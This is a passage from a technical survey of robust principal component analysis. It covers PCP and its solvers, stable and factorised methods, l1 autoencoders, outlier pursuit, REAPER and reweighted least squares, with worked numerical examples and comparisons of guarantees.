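1. They reduce the problem to random signs. Suppose PCP succeeds when each entry is wrong with probability 2ρ and the signs are random. Delete every error whose sign disagrees with the adversary's choice. What remains has the adversary's signs and an error probability of ρ. Deleting errors never makes a solvable problem unsolvable, so PCP succeeds here too.
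2. They match the signs at the corrupted places. Among all matrices orthogonal to T that equal ±λ there as required, they take the one with the smallest Frobenius norm. A matrix of random signs with density ρ has operator norm at most about 4√(nρ). Multiplying by λ = 1/√n gives 4√ρ, which is small if few entries are wrong. The weight 1/√n makes this bound independent of n.
3. They cancel UVᵀ at the corrupted places with a second matrix, which they build by David Gross's "golfing scheme". It covers the clean places with about 2 log n random batches and uses one batch at a time to correct the remaining discrepancy. Each stroke shrinks the discrepancy by a factor of at least e, so at the end it is at most √r/n².
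4. They add the two matrices to obtain W and check the conditions. Because the discrepancy never quite reaches zero, they use a relaxed certificate that tolerates a small mismatch at the corrupted places. Incoherence keeps the entries of UVᵀ small enough for Q to stay below λ at the clean places.

The second and third steps rely on the errors being in random positions. If the errors filled a column, a nonzero matrix in T could be zero at every uncorrupted entry, and no certificate would exist.

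### Solving the programme

General-purpose interior-point solvers can handle PCP only up to n of about 100, because the cost of each step grows like n⁶. Lin, Chen and Ma (2010), in *The Augmented Lagrange Multiplier Method for Exact Recovery of Corrupted Low-Rank Matrices*, developed a much faster solver. It adds two terms to the cost that penalise any gap between M and L + S:

‖L‖∗ + λ‖S‖₁ + ⟨Y, M − L − S⟩ + (β/2)‖M − L − S‖².

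The last norm is the Frobenius norm, β is a positive number, Y is a matrix of multipliers, and ⟨·,·⟩ sums the products of matching entries. One iteration has three steps.

1. Update L. Compute the SVD of M − S + Y/β, subtract 1/β from every singular value, and set any that would become negative to zero.
2. Update S. Compute M − L + Y/β with the new L, and move every entry towards zero by λ/β, stopping at zero.
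3. Update Y by adding β(M − L − S).

The first two steps each minimise the cost exactly over one matrix while the other stays fixed. (The listing in Candès and colleagues has misprints in both thresholds and one sign. The formulas here follow Lin and colleagues.)

In the 100 × 100 example, the value Candès and colleagues recommend, β = n²/(4‖M‖₁), gives 1/β = 4.4 and λ/β = 0.44. S and Y start at zero. M has two nonzero singular values, about 1,001 and 99, and the first step lowers both by 4.4. The difference M − L is then 4.4 at the corrupted entry and at most 0.044 elsewhere, so the second step sets S to 3.96 at the corrupted entry and to zero elsewhere. S now has the error's location but only a small part of its size. The third step sets Y to 0.1 at the corrupted entry, the value a certificate must have there. When the method converges, Y satisfies the certificate's conditions, except that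 the strict inequalities may hold with equality.

With β fixed, S grows by 3.96 in each further iteration, so this example takes about 250 iterations. The stopping rule of Candès and colleagues would end it too early, because it checks only whether M − L − S is small. That difference is zero after the second iteration, when S has reached 7.92 of the true 1,000. It is safer to also require that S has stopped changing.

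Lin and colleagues let β grow during the run and proved that the method converges if β never decreases and the sum of 1/β over all iterations is infinite. If the sum is finite, the method can fail to converge. In the example, S gains 0.9/β per iteration at the corrupted entry, so if β grew too fast, S would never reach 1,000.

Computing the SVD takes most of the running time. Lin and colleagues report that their method is at least five times faster than the best earlier algorithm. Simple iterative thresholding needed about 10,000 iterations, which took eight hours for n = 800 on an ordinary computer of the time.

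### Simulations

Candès and colleagues tested the theorem on random matrices with n from 500 to 3,000, mostly of rank 0.05n. They added errors of +1 or −1 to a random 5% or 10% of the entries. PCP found the correct rank and the correct number of errors every time. The relative Frobenius error in L₀ was between 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, and the solver needed only 15 to 17 partial SVDs. At n = 1,000 the rank was 50, well above the 21 that the theorem would allow if both its constants were 1, so the theorem appears to be conservative.

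To find where recovery fails, Candès and colleagues ran a second experiment with n = 400, varying the rank and the share of corrupted entries and running ten trials for each combination. They counted a trial as a success if the relative error was at most 0.001. Recovery succeeded over a large region of low ranks and small shares of corrupted entries, including cases where S₀ had 20 times the Frobenius norm of L₀.

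They then gave every error the same sign as the entry of L₀ that it corrupted, which should make the two parts harder to separate. If anything, the region of success looked slightly larger. Giving the algorithm the locations of the unusable entries, so that it only had to fill them in, enlarged the region much more. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in locating the errors.

Real images do not satisfy the assumptions, because people and shadows cover connected patches of pixels. PCP still separated the background from the pedestrians in 200 frames of airport video, and it removed shadows and reflections from photographs of faces. Candès and colleagues judged these results by eye. The video took about 43 minutes and 806 iterations, many more iterations than random matrices needed. One person who stood still throughout the video appeared in the background, because an error that repeats in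 every column is part of the low-rank matrix under this model.

### Small noise on every entry

Real data are rarely exactly low-rank apart from a few errors. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2010), in *Stable Principal Component Pursuit*, therefore added a dense noise matrix Z₀ to the model, so that M = L₀ + S₀ + Z₀. They assume only that the Frobenius norm of Z₀ is at most δ. Their programme minimises the same cost as PCP but requires only that

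‖M − L − S‖ ≤ δ.

Under the conditions of the PCP theorem, with smaller constants, the solution satisfies with high probability

‖L − L₀‖² + ‖S − S₀‖² ≤ C·n²δ²,

where all norms are Frobenius norms and C is a constant. The proof gives an explicit bound of (8√5·n + √2)·δ on the square root of the left side. The bound covers noise that an adversary chooses within the budget δ, on top of gross errors at random places. It is also very loose. For n = 200 it allows a total error of about 3,600 times δ.

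In simulations with random noise, the programme did far better than its guarantee. Zhou and colleagues compared it with an oracle given the locations of the gross errors and the row and column spaces of L₀. With n = 200, rank 10 and 20% of the entries corrupted, the programme's error was only about twice the oracle's. They concluded that their error bound is probably too large by a factor of n.

Chen and colleagues closed most of this gap for random noise. They studied a version of the programme that penalises the misfit instead of limiting it:

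minimise ½‖M − L − S‖² + λ‖L‖∗ + τ‖S‖₁.

For independent noise of typical size σ in each entry, they set λ to a multiple of σ√n and τ to a multiple of σ√(log n). The ratio τ/λ is then close to PCP's weight of 1/√n, apart from the logarithm. If L₀ has bounded rank, bounded incoherence and singular values of similar size, the error is at most of order

σ√n in Frobenius norm, and σ√(log n / n) in any single entry.

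For the same noise, δ is about σn, so the bound of Zhou and colleagues is of order σn². At n = 1,000 the improvement is a factor of about 30,000, ignoring constants. No method can improve on the order σ√n, even when all the gross errors are known. The bound on single entries also implies that the remaining error is spread over the matrix rather than concentrated in a few entries. Chen and colleagues also allow missing data. If each entry is available with probability p, both bounds grow by a factor of 1/√p.

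On its own, a certificate from the noiseless case gives only a loose error bound. Chen and colleagues used such a bound to show that the convex solution is almost the same as the output of a factorised algorithm, which searches directly over products of two thin matrices and is easier to analyse. The next section covers these algorithms as practical methods.

The sharper bounds require stronger assumptions. The share of gross errors must be below a constant divided by log n, and it must shrink further as the rank grows. In simulations, the error hardly depended on the rank, which suggests that the second restriction comes from the proof. The signs of the gross errors must also be random, and this condition is harder to remove than in the noiseless case. Suppose that all the gross errors are positive and only a few times larger than the noise. Their average is a constant matrix, which has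 rank one, and their deviations from it look like ordinary noise. The programme then absorbs the constant matrix into L, and the error grows to order σn/log n, which is more than a few enormous gross errors would cause.

The noise must also be random. For noise that an adversary chooses with Frobenius norm at most δ, Chen and colleagues cite a bound of order √n·δ for a similar programme. This improves on the n·δ bound of Zhou and colleagues, but it still grows with the size of the matrix.

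## Corrupted entries: factorised methods, and why a linear autoencoder with absolute error fails

PCP is slow on large matrices because its solver computes a singular value decomposition in every iteration. A full SVD of an n × n matrix takes on the order of n³ operations. Computing only the k leading singular directions takes about kn², which is far fewer when the solver's current estimate of L₀ has low rank. But the intermediate estimates can have high rank even when the final one has low rank. In *Non-convex Robust PCA*, Netrapalli, Niranjan and colleagues (2014) report a test with errors in 40% of the entries, in which the estimates reached ranks above 500 although the true rank was 5.

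Faster methods fix the rank r in advance. Most of them write the low-rank matrix as a product FGᵀ, where F and G have only r columns each, and search over the two factors. This also reduces the number of unknowns, as Zhang and Yang (2017) point out in *Robust PCA by Manifold Optimization*. A 10,000 × 8,000 matrix has 80 million entries, but its factors at rank 200 have only 3.6 million. But the problem is no longer convex, so each method needs its own proof that it does not get stuck at a wrong answer.

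### Alternating projections

The method of Netrapalli and colleagues keeps the full matrix but limits its rank. It first moves into S every entry of M that is at least 4μr/n times the largest singular value of M. Then it alternates between two steps:

1. Set L to the best rank-k approximation of M − S.
2. Compute M − L, copy into S every entry whose absolute value reaches a threshold, and set the rest of S to zero.

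The threshold in iteration t is (4μr/n)·(σₖ₊₁ + σₖ/2ᵗ), where the σ's are the singular values of M − S. It falls as the iterations proceed, so the method removes the largest errors first.

In the earlier example of a 100 × 100 matrix of ones with an error of 1,000 added to the corner entry, the first threshold is about 40, so the whole corner entry, 1,001, goes into S. This leaves a matrix of ones with a zero in the corner, and its best rank-one approximation has 0.98 there. After one iteration the corner entry of S is 1,000.02, and each further iteration shrinks the remaining error by a factor of about 50. The PCP solver with a fixed β took about 250 iterations.

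For higher ranks, the method works in stages, with k rising from 1 to r. After the first thresholding, the remaining errors can still be as large as the leading part of L₀ allows. These errors would obscure the weaker singular directions, so the method estimates those directions only after removing more of the errors.

The theorem guarantees recovery to any desired accuracy if the share of wrong entries in every row and column is at most

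α = 1/(512μr).

An adversary may choose the positions and values of the errors. The proof shows that S never contains a clean entry and that the largest remaining error keeps shrinking. The Davis–Kahan bound is too weak for this because it controls only the overall angle of the subspace, while thresholding requires every entry of L to be accurate. Netrapalli and colleagues derived an entrywise bound from the incoherence of L₀ and the sparsity of the errors.

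The order 1/(μr) is the best possible, but the constant is small. The theorem does not cover the example above, because one error in a row of 100 is already 1%. For r = μ = 1 and n = 10,000, the theorem allows 19 errors per row, compared with eight under the corollary of Chandrasekaran and colleagues. At n = 1,000,000, the limits are 1,953 and 83.

On 3,417 frames of escalator video, alternating projections took 63.2 seconds and PCP took 1,688.9. An ordinary rank-10 PCA took 3.1 seconds but left shadows of people in the background. Alternating projections also removed the escalator's moving steps from the background, while PCP kept them. The experiments used a simpler threshold than the theorem, with μ tuned by cross-validation on the real data, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these results. A later variant, *Accelerated Alternating Projections for Robust Principal Component Analysis*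 (2017), avoids computing the SVD of a full-size matrix in each iteration.

### Gradient descent on the factors

Yi, Park and colleagues (2016), in *Fast Algorithms for Robust PCA via Gradient Descent*, needed only one SVD in total. Their method takes the rank r and the share α as inputs. It begins by removing every entry of M that is among the largest α share of both its row and its column. The leading r singular directions of what remains give the first F and G. Each iteration then has two steps:

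1. Recompute S from M − FGᵀ with the same row-and-column rule, but with a share of 2α.
2. Take a gradient step on F and G to reduce ½‖FGᵀ + S − M‖² + ⅛‖FᵀF − GᵀG‖², and shorten any row of F or G that has become too long for an incoherent matrix.

The second term of the cost keeps the factors at a similar scale, since doubling F and halving G would leave the product unchanged.

The first removal makes the method insensitive to the size of the errors. An error more than twice as large as the largest clean entry ranks among the largest entries in both its row and its column, so the rule removes it. Any error that remains is therefore at most twice the largest clean entry, which incoherence bounds by μrσ₁/n. The remaining matrix therefore differs from L₀ by at most 4αμrσ₁ in operator norm. For small α, the starting point is close enough to L₀ for gradient descent to converge.

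Let χ be the condition number of L₀, the ratio σ₁/σᵣ. The full guarantee requires α to be at most a constant times the smaller of

1/(μr√(χr)) and 1/(μrχ²).

For bounded χ, this is a factor of √r below the best possible order. The loss arises at the starting point, where the proof converts an operator-norm bound into a Frobenius-norm bound. As a remedy, Yi and colleagues mention running alternating projections first to get a good starting point, then switching to gradient descent.

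The table compares the guarantees for an n × n matrix with bounded χ, errors at places an adversary chooses, and a target error t.

| Method | Tolerated share of errors per row and column | Order of the running time |
|---|---|---|
| PCP | order 1/(μr) | n³/t |
| Alternating projections | 1/(512μr) | r²n² log(1/t) |
| Gradient descent on factors | order 1/(μr√r) | rn² log(1/t) |

The last running time matches that of ordinary PCA. Yi and colleagues reduced it further by using only a random sample of the entries. About μ²r²n log n entries are enough, up to a constant that depends on χ, and the method still tolerates the same share of errors. In one simulation with n = 200,000, they recovered the matrix from about 0.1% of its 40 billion entries.

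Zhang and Yang ran gradient descent on the curved surface of rank-r matrices instead of on the factors. Each step moves within the tangent space, which is the set T from the dual certificate, and then returns to the surface. One way of returning needs no SVD. They state that their method tolerates χ times as much corruption as that of Yi and colleagues, whose condition they give as order 1/(χμr√r). Compared with the two-part condition above, and ignoring constants, the gain is only a factor of χ/√r, and there is none unless χ exceeds √r.

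### Minimising the sum of absolute residuals

An even simpler approach drops S and minimises

‖FGᵀ − M‖₁

over factors with k columns each. If FGᵀ = L₀, the residuals are exactly the errors, with their signs reversed. A subgradient method can carry out the minimisation without any SVD. Let Λ be the matrix of the signs of the residuals. One iteration subtracts a small multiple of ΛG from F and the same multiple of ΛᵀF from G. A gross error has no more influence on a step than a tiny one, because only its sign enters.

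Finding the global minimum is NP-hard in general, and until recently most theory covered only rank one without errors. Gong, Lai and Ma (2026), in *Certifying optimality in nonconvex robust PCA*, analysed the cost around the true factorisations, meaning the pairs of rank-r factors with FGᵀ = L₀. They assume an m × n matrix in which each entry is wrong independently with probability p. If p is at most of order 1/log(mn), and r is at most of order √(min(m, n)/μ)/log(mn), then with high probability:

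- For k = r, every true factorisation is a sharp local minimum, which means that the cost rises at least in proportion to the distance from the set of true factorisations.
- For k > r, every true factorisation is a strict saddle. The gradient condition for a minimum still holds, but some direction lowers the cost at second order.

The proof uses a certificate much like the one for PCP, with 1 in place of λ and without the term UVᵀ. Such a certificate exists, whatever the size of the errors, if every matrix in T has clearly less than half of its ℓ1 norm on the corrupted entries.

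The matrix of ones shows where the saddle comes from. With k = 2, each factor has a spare second column. If we put a number s at the top of both spare columns and zeros below, the corner entry of the product increases by s², and the absolute error falls from 1,000 to 1,000 − s². At s² = 1,000 the error is zero, and the factors reproduce the corrupted matrix exactly.

Even with the correct rank, the global minimum can fit the corruption. If the corruption in the corner grows from 1,000 to 40,000, the true matrix has a total absolute error of 40,000. The rank-one matrix with 40,001 in the corner, about 200 in the rest of the first row and column, and 1 everywhere else has a total absolute error of about 39,400. The true factorisation is still a local minimum, but no longer the global one. Gong and colleagues proved that for any nonzero L₀ and any choice of corrupted entries, some corruption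 values give a wrong matrix a lower total absolute error than the true one. PCP would still return the matrix of ones here, because its certificate guarantees a global optimum whatever the size of the corruption.

Success therefore depends on where the search starts. Sharpness implies fast convergence from a nearby starting point, but the proof covers only a very small neighbourhood. For the matrix of ones and k = 1, its radius is at most 0.025, while the two factors together have length 14. In practice, Gong and colleagues start from small factors and halve the step size whenever the objective has not fallen for ten iterations.

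They compared five methods on random 10,000 × 8,000 matrices of true rank 200, with a search rank k of 400. The figures are averages over ten matrices, and the error is the relative Frobenius error in L₀.

| Method | Time (seconds) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Subgradient method on absolute residuals | 199.4 | 8.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| PCP | 479.1 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Accelerated alternating projections | 196.0 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
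| Gradient descent on factors | 254.1 | 0.078 |
| Factorised alternating minimisation | 321.0 | 0.46 |

The last method is the factorised algorithm that Chen and colleagues used to analyse the convex programme. Gong and colleagues wrote their own code for the last two methods because they found no public implementations. The guarantee for gradient descent on factors also assumes the exact rank, so a search rank of twice the true rank probably put it at a disadvantage. The large errors in the last two rows are therefore weak evidence of how these methods perform when the rank is known.

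PCP did better in this comparison than its reputation suggests. It took about two and a half times as long as the subgradient method and reached high accuracy without needing the rank as an input.

The theorem does not explain the winner's result. With k = 400 and r = 200, the true factorisations are strict saddles, yet the method converged to one. Gong and colleagues leave the reason open and note that accuracy is better when the search rank is exact. The benchmark's rank is also far outside the theorem's range. Even if the theorem's unspecified constant and μ were both 1, it would cover ranks only up to 4 at this size.

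### The same loss in a linear autoencoder

The factorised problem closely resembles a linear autoencoder, with F as the decoder and each column of Gᵀ as the code of one sample. However, the optimiser can choose each code freely, whereas an autoencoder has to compute it from the sample x as W₁x. Under squared error this restriction doesn't change the optimum, because when F has orthonormal columns, the best code for x is Fᵀx, which is linear in x.

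Under absolute error the two problems separate. Li, Mehta and colleagues (2020), in *Rethink Autoencoders*, replaced the squared error of the linear autoencoder with the ℓ1 norm, which gives the problem

minimise ‖M − W₂W₁M‖₁.

They concluded that this autoencoder provably fails to recover the clean data, while the ℓ1 factorisation succeeds. They assume that L₀ has rank exactly k and suppose, for contradiction, that the autoencoder recovers it, so that W₂W₁M = L₀.

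1. The columns of L₀ span k dimensions, so the k columns of W₂ must be linearly independent.
2. W₂ then loses no information about the codes, so W₁M has the same row space as L₀.
3. Every row of W₁M is a linear combination of the rows of M. The rows of the clean matrix must therefore be combinations of the rows of the corrupted one.

Sparse errors generally make this impossible, because they change the rows of M in ways that no fixed combination can undo. (The paper's last step goes too far in requiring the row spaces of M and L₀ to be equal. It is enough for the first to contain the second.)

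The problem already appears with three coordinates. Suppose that all clean samples are multiples of (1, 1, 1), and that the training data include (1 + a, 1, 1), (1, 1 + a, 1) and (1, 1, 1 + a) for some large a. A linear encoder into one dimension is a weighted sum of the coordinates. It can give all three samples the same code as (1, 1, 1) only if every weight is zero, but then it maps every input to zero. A factorisation can choose each sample's code freely, so it can assign the code 1 to all three samples and leave a single nonzero residual, a, in each.

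There are two exceptions. If the errors always hit the same few coordinates, such as those of a broken sensor, a linear map can usually ignore these coordinates and fill them in from the others. The other exception is data with no more samples than coordinates, provided the columns of M are linearly independent. W₂W₁M can then equal any matrix of rank at most k, including L₀, so the autoencoder is as flexible on the training data as the factorisation. A short video with more pixels than frames can satisfy this condition. However, the map that recovers L₀ is fitted to the particular errors in the training set, so there is no reason to expect it to remove errors from new inputs.

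In simulations with ranks up to 20 and up to about 70% of the entries corrupted, Li, Mehta and colleagues found that the ℓ1 autoencoder almost always failed. The ℓ1 factorisation succeeded over a larger range than PCP and still worked reasonably well when the rank was set too high.

### Removing sparse errors from a new input

Any of the successful methods can recover the principal subspace by cleaning the training data, but the projector P onto that subspace is still a poor way to reconstruct a new input with sparse errors. Suppose the subspace is the line through the vector of 100 ones, and the new input is this vector with 1,000 added to one coordinate. P replaces every coordinate with the average, which is 11 instead of 1. Any linear map that preserves the clean subspace has the same weakness, because there is at least one coordinate where an error changes the output in proportion to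 the error's size.

The remedy is to make the encoder nonlinear and keep the linear decoder. Let the columns of Uₖ be an orthonormal basis of the known subspace. For each new input x, find the code z that minimises

‖x − Uₖz‖₁,

and reconstruct x as Uₖz. This is ℓ1 regression, a convex problem that a linear programme can solve. In the example it replaces the average with the median, so the reconstruction is exactly the vector of ones. It is also how the factorisation chooses the code of each training sample once F is fixed.

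A short argument gives a guarantee. Let the clean input lie in the subspace, and let q of its d coordinates be wrong. ℓ1 regression recovers the clean input if every nonzero vector in the subspace has less than half of its ℓ1 norm on those q coordinates, because moving to any other point of the subspace then adds more to the cost than it saves. No entry of P exceeds μk/d, so no vector in the subspace can have more than a μk/d share of its ℓ1 norm on a single coordinate. Recovery is therefore exact whenever

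q < d/(2μk),

wherever the errors are and however large. The tolerated share of wrong coordinates is of order 1/(μk), the same order as in the best guarantees for training data with errors at adversarial places.

*Robustness to Sparse Adversarial Corruption in Arbitrary Linear Measurements* (Halder, Reiffers-Masson and colleagues, 2026) determines what any decoder can recover from y = Az + e, where the matrix A is known and at most q entries of e are nonzero. With A = Uₖ, this is the problem of a new input with sparse errors. A decoder can recover every z if and only if Az has more than 2q nonzero entries for every nonzero z. Otherwise, two different codes produce vectors that differ in at most 2q entries, and an adversary can make them identical by changing up to q entries of each.

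A decoder that achieves this limit picks the z for which y − Az has the fewest nonzero entries. For a d × k matrix with independent Gaussian entries, it recovers z from up to q = (d − k)/2 errors, which is 45 when d = 100 and k = 10. For the same d and k, the bound for ℓ1 regression guarantees recovery from at most four errors, but the bound is only a sufficient condition, so ℓ1 regression may tolerate more. Minimising the number of nonzero residuals is a combinatorial problem, however, and Halder and colleagues do not prove that ℓ1 regression reaches the same limit.

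When full recovery is impossible, part of the code may still be recoverable. Suppose that three coordinates of the input equal z₁, two equal z₂, and one of the five may be wrong. A majority vote still reveals z₁, but if the two copies of z₂ disagree, there is no way to tell which is correct. Halder and colleagues proved that the recoverable part of z is in general its projection onto the intersection of the row spaces that remain after deleting any 2q rows of A. Computing that intersection is NP-hard for arbitrary matrices. For Gaussian matrices, the whole code is recoverable up to (d − k)/2 errors, and beyond that no part of it is certain to be.

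These results assume the subspace is known exactly and the other coordinates are free of noise. ℓ1 regression also requires solving an optimisation problem for every new input, which a trained encoder would avoid. A nonlinear encoder can learn some of this computation, and *Robust Autoencoders for Collective Corruption Removal* (2023) reports that deep autoencoders trained with an ℓ1 loss also cleaned corrupted images outside their training sets.

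## Corrupted samples: outlier pursuit and least-distance subspaces

The methods for corrupted entries need most entries in each sample to be clean. If an experiment fails or an attacker invents a user profile, every entry of a sample can be wrong. No method can then restore the true values, so the aim is to recover the subspace of the clean samples and identify the corrupted ones.

PCP is poorly suited to corrupted samples. Suppose we replace two columns of the earlier 100 × 100 matrix of ones with a·(1, −1, 1, −1, …), where a > 0. The other 98 columns lie on one line, and the two outliers are perpendicular to it. PCP's weight is 0.1, so moving both outliers into S adds 0.1 × 200a = 20a to the objective. Leaving them in L adds only about 14.1a to the nuclear norm, because they are parallel. PCP therefore returns an L with the wrong column space for every such a. The ℓ1 norm counts each entry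 separately, so one bad column adds as much as 100 scattered errors of the same size.

### Outlier pursuit

Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi (2010), in *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit*, charge for the length of each bad column instead. Their programme splits the data matrix X into L and a matrix C with columns c₁, …, cₙ:

minimise ‖L‖∗ + λ(‖c₁‖ + … + ‖cₙ‖) subject to L + C = X.

A sum of lengths favours solutions in which most columns of C are exactly zero, just as the ℓ1 norm favours zero entries.

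The theorem needs only half of the earlier incoherence condition. Let UDVᵀ be the singular value decomposition of the clean samples, which span r dimensions. Each row of V belongs to one sample. The incoherence μ is now the smallest number for which no row has a squared length above μr divided by the number of clean samples. It is large if some direction of the subspace appears in only a few samples. Outlier pursuit recovers the column space exactly, and identifies every outlier outside it, if

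(number of outliers) / (number of clean samples) ≤ 9/(121μr).

The outliers can lie anywhere. The weight is λ = 3/(7√m) for m outliers, and an upper bound can be used in place of m because replacing outliers with clean points never makes the method fail. The guarantee places no condition on U, so the subspace may even be a coordinate axis, and rotating all the data does not affect whether the method succeeds.

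In the example with two bad columns, the ratio is 2/98, or about 0.02, which is below the limit of 0.074. Moving the outliers into C now adds 6.1a to the objective, compared with 14.1a for leaving them in L.

The programme does not recover the outliers' clean values. In the earlier data set of 100 points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), a single outlier at (10, 10) turns PCA's line by 32 degrees. Outlier pursuit finds the horizontal line exactly and flags the outlier, but splits the point into (2.63, 0) in L and (7.37, 10) in C. The value 2.63 only balances the two terms of the objective and does not estimate the point's clean value. Xu and colleagues explicitly say that the method does not recover both matrices, although Lerman and Maunu state in their overview that it does.

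This also changes the proof, because the true pair of matrices is generally not optimal and so has no dual certificate. Xu and colleagues first define an oracle problem that restricts L to the correct column space and C to the correct columns. They then construct a certificate to prove that the oracle problem's solution also solves the original programme.

For μ = 1, the theorem allows 6.9% outliers when r = 1 and 0.7% when r = 10. No method can guarantee recovery once the share of outliers reaches 1/(r + 1), which is 50% and 9% in these two cases. If equally many samples lie on each of r + 1 independent lines, any r of the lines span an r-dimensional subspace, and the data give no way to tell which r lines are the clean ones. The order 1/r is therefore the best possible for arbitrary outliers, though there is a large gap between the constants in the two bounds.

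With additional noise of Frobenius norm δ and a stricter limit on the outliers, L is within 10√n·δ of a matrix with the correct column space. The recommended λ did not work well in Lerman and Maunu's tests, and they used 0.8√(d/n) instead.

### Minimising distances instead of squared distances

Suppose we fix the rank of L at k instead of penalising its nuclear norm. The best C then consists of the residuals x − Px, and outlier pursuit turns into an older and simpler problem:

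minimise ‖x₁ − Px₁‖ + … + ‖xₙ − Pxₙ‖ over orthogonal projectors P of rank k.

This objective sums the distances from the points to the subspace, whereas PCA sums the squared distances. Doubling an outlier's distance therefore doubles its contribution to the sum instead of quadrupling it. The same sum reappears later in a worst-case objective.

Take the 100 horizontal points with one outlier at (0, a). A line at an angle φ to the horizontal has a total distance of

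100 sin φ + a cos φ.

Between 0 and 90 degrees, this function is lowest at one of the two ends. It equals a at 0 degrees and 100 at 90 degrees, so the best line stays horizontal until a exceeds 100, whereas PCA's line turns once a exceeds 10. An outlier at (a, a) does not move the best line until a reaches about 71.

A single point can still determine the fit if it is far enough away, so the breakdown point remains 1/n. The usual remedy is to scale every sample to length 1 before fitting. Turning the line would then take more than 100 outliers on the vertical axis. But scaling also magnifies outliers close to the origin, which were harmless before, and it requires a reliable centre for the data. The geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the samples, can serve as the centre.

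Removing the squares makes the problem much harder. Even approximating the minimum closely is NP-hard in general. Building the subspace one direction at a time works for PCA but is unsafe here. Lerman and Maunu point out that the line with the smallest sum of distances generally lies outside the true subspace when that subspace has two or more dimensions.

### REAPER, a convex relaxation

An orthogonal projector of rank k is a symmetric matrix with k eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. *Robust computation of linear models by convex relaxation* (Lerman, McCoy and colleagues, 2012) allows the eigenvalues to take any value from 0 to 1, as long as they sum to k. The resulting matrices form the smallest convex set that contains all the rank-k projectors. The paper's method, REAPER, minimises the sum of distances over this set, then takes the span of the top k eigenvectors of the solution.

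The guarantee compares two quantities.

- Permeance measures how well the clean samples fill the subspace. It is the smallest value of Σ|uᵀx| over unit vectors u in the subspace, where the sum runs over the clean samples. It is zero if the clean samples miss some direction.
- Alignment measures how much the outliers point the same way. It is the operator norm of the matrix of outliers, times the operator norm of a second matrix. To form the second matrix, remove each outlier's component in the subspace and scale the remainder to length 1.

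If the clean samples lie exactly in the subspace, REAPER recovers it whenever

permeance/(4√k) > alignment.

For the 100 horizontal points, the left side is 25. One outlier at (0, a) has alignment a, so the theorem covers distances up to 25, but REAPER succeeds up to 100, the same threshold as for the original problem.

Many outliers can be harmless if they point in different directions. Suppose the space has 1,001 dimensions, the clean points lie along one axis, and each of the other 1,000 axes has one outlier of length 11. The outliers' alignment is only 11, so REAPER finds the clean line. PCA picks one of the outliers' axes, because the outlier's squared length, 11² = 121, exceeds the clean points' sum of squares, 100. If all 1,000 outliers lay on the same axis, their alignment would be 11,000.

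Suppose the clean samples lie near the subspace but not exactly on it. Let R be the sum of their distances from it, and let s be the left side of the condition minus the right. If s > R, the nuclear norm of the difference between the two projectors is at most 4R/(s − R).

For Gaussian clean samples in the subspace and Gaussian outliers in the whole space, the condition requires the number of clean samples per dimension of the subspace to exceed a constant plus a constant multiple of the number of outliers per dimension of the whole space. Outliers can greatly outnumber clean samples if k is much smaller than d. The theorem for outlier pursuit always requires at least 13r clean samples per outlier, but it also covers outliers placed by an adversary.

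Lerman and colleagues tested REAPER on 32 photographs of one face under varying light, mixed with several hundred unrelated images. They fitted nine-dimensional subspaces and measured how well the subspaces described 32 other photographs of the same face. Applying REAPER to samples scaled to length 1 worked best, ahead of outlier pursuit, ordinary PCA and PCA on scaled samples.

### Solving it by reweighting

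Iteratively reweighted least squares reduces the least-distance subspace problem to a series of weighted PCAs. Each PCA divides a point's squared distance to the new subspace by its distance to the previous one, so as the subspaces converge, the result approaches the distance itself.

1. Give every sample the weight 1.
2. Add up the matrices xxᵀ, each multiplied by its sample's weight, and take the span of the top k eigenvectors of the sum as the new subspace.
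3. Compute each sample's distance from the subspace, and set its weight to 1/max(distance, ε), where ε is a small positive number that keeps the weights finite.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subspace stops moving.

With the outlier at (10, 10), the first round is ordinary PCA and gives a line at 31.7 degrees. The outlier is 3.2 away from this line and the clean points are 0.53 away, so each clean point gets about six times the outlier's weight. The next three rounds give lines at 9.0, 1.1 and 0.1 degrees.

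This version fails if the outlier is at (0, 10.1). PCA's first line is vertical and passes through the outlier, which then receives the very large weight 1/ε. The line stays vertical from then on, even though its total distance is 100 and the horizontal line's is only 10.1.

REAPER's solver escapes because its step 2 keeps all the eigenvectors and gives the i-th one the eigenvalue max(0, 1 − θ/λᵢ), where λᵢ is the eigenvalue of the weighted sum and θ makes the new eigenvalues add up to k. If λₖ₊₁ = 0, the solver uses the ordinary projector. In the example, the horizontal direction gets the eigenvalue 0.495 in the first round, then 0.907, 0.990 and 0.999. Lerman and colleagues proved that the final sum of distances is within nε/2 of REAPER's minimum, unless the samples all lie in a union of two smaller subspaces. Each round takes on the order of nd² operations when n is larger than d. About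 20 rounds were usually enough on real data, and hard synthetic problems took up to 200.

*A Novel M-Estimator for Robust PCA* (2011) presents a related relaxation that drops one of REAPER's constraints. It is faster than REAPER and has a more complete convergence theory. But Lerman and Maunu report that it needs at least 1.5d outliers spread through the whole space, so users may have to add artificial ones.

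The simpler algorithm, without the relaxation, long had no guarantee of reaching the right subspace from an arbitrary start. In 2025, *Global Convergence of Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares for Robust Subspace Recovery* gave one for a version that sets ε in each round to the smaller of its previous value and a chosen quantile of the current distances, so that ε shrinks as the fit improves. If the clean samples lie exactly in the subspace and satisfy conditions on spread and alignment, this version converges to the true subspace from any start, and the excess in the sum of distances shrinks at least geometrically.

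One of the theorem's strict conditions requires the clean samples to have at least ten times as much total squared length in their weakest direction as the outliers have in their strongest. PCA is then already within six degrees of the true subspace, so the theorem guarantees that the algorithm can make a good estimate exact, but not that it can correct a completely wrong one. The theorem does not cover the outlier at (0, 10.1). The new rule for ε does not help there, because starting from the vertical line it sets ε to 1, which makes all the weights equal, and the next round is PCA again.

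### The older statistical methods

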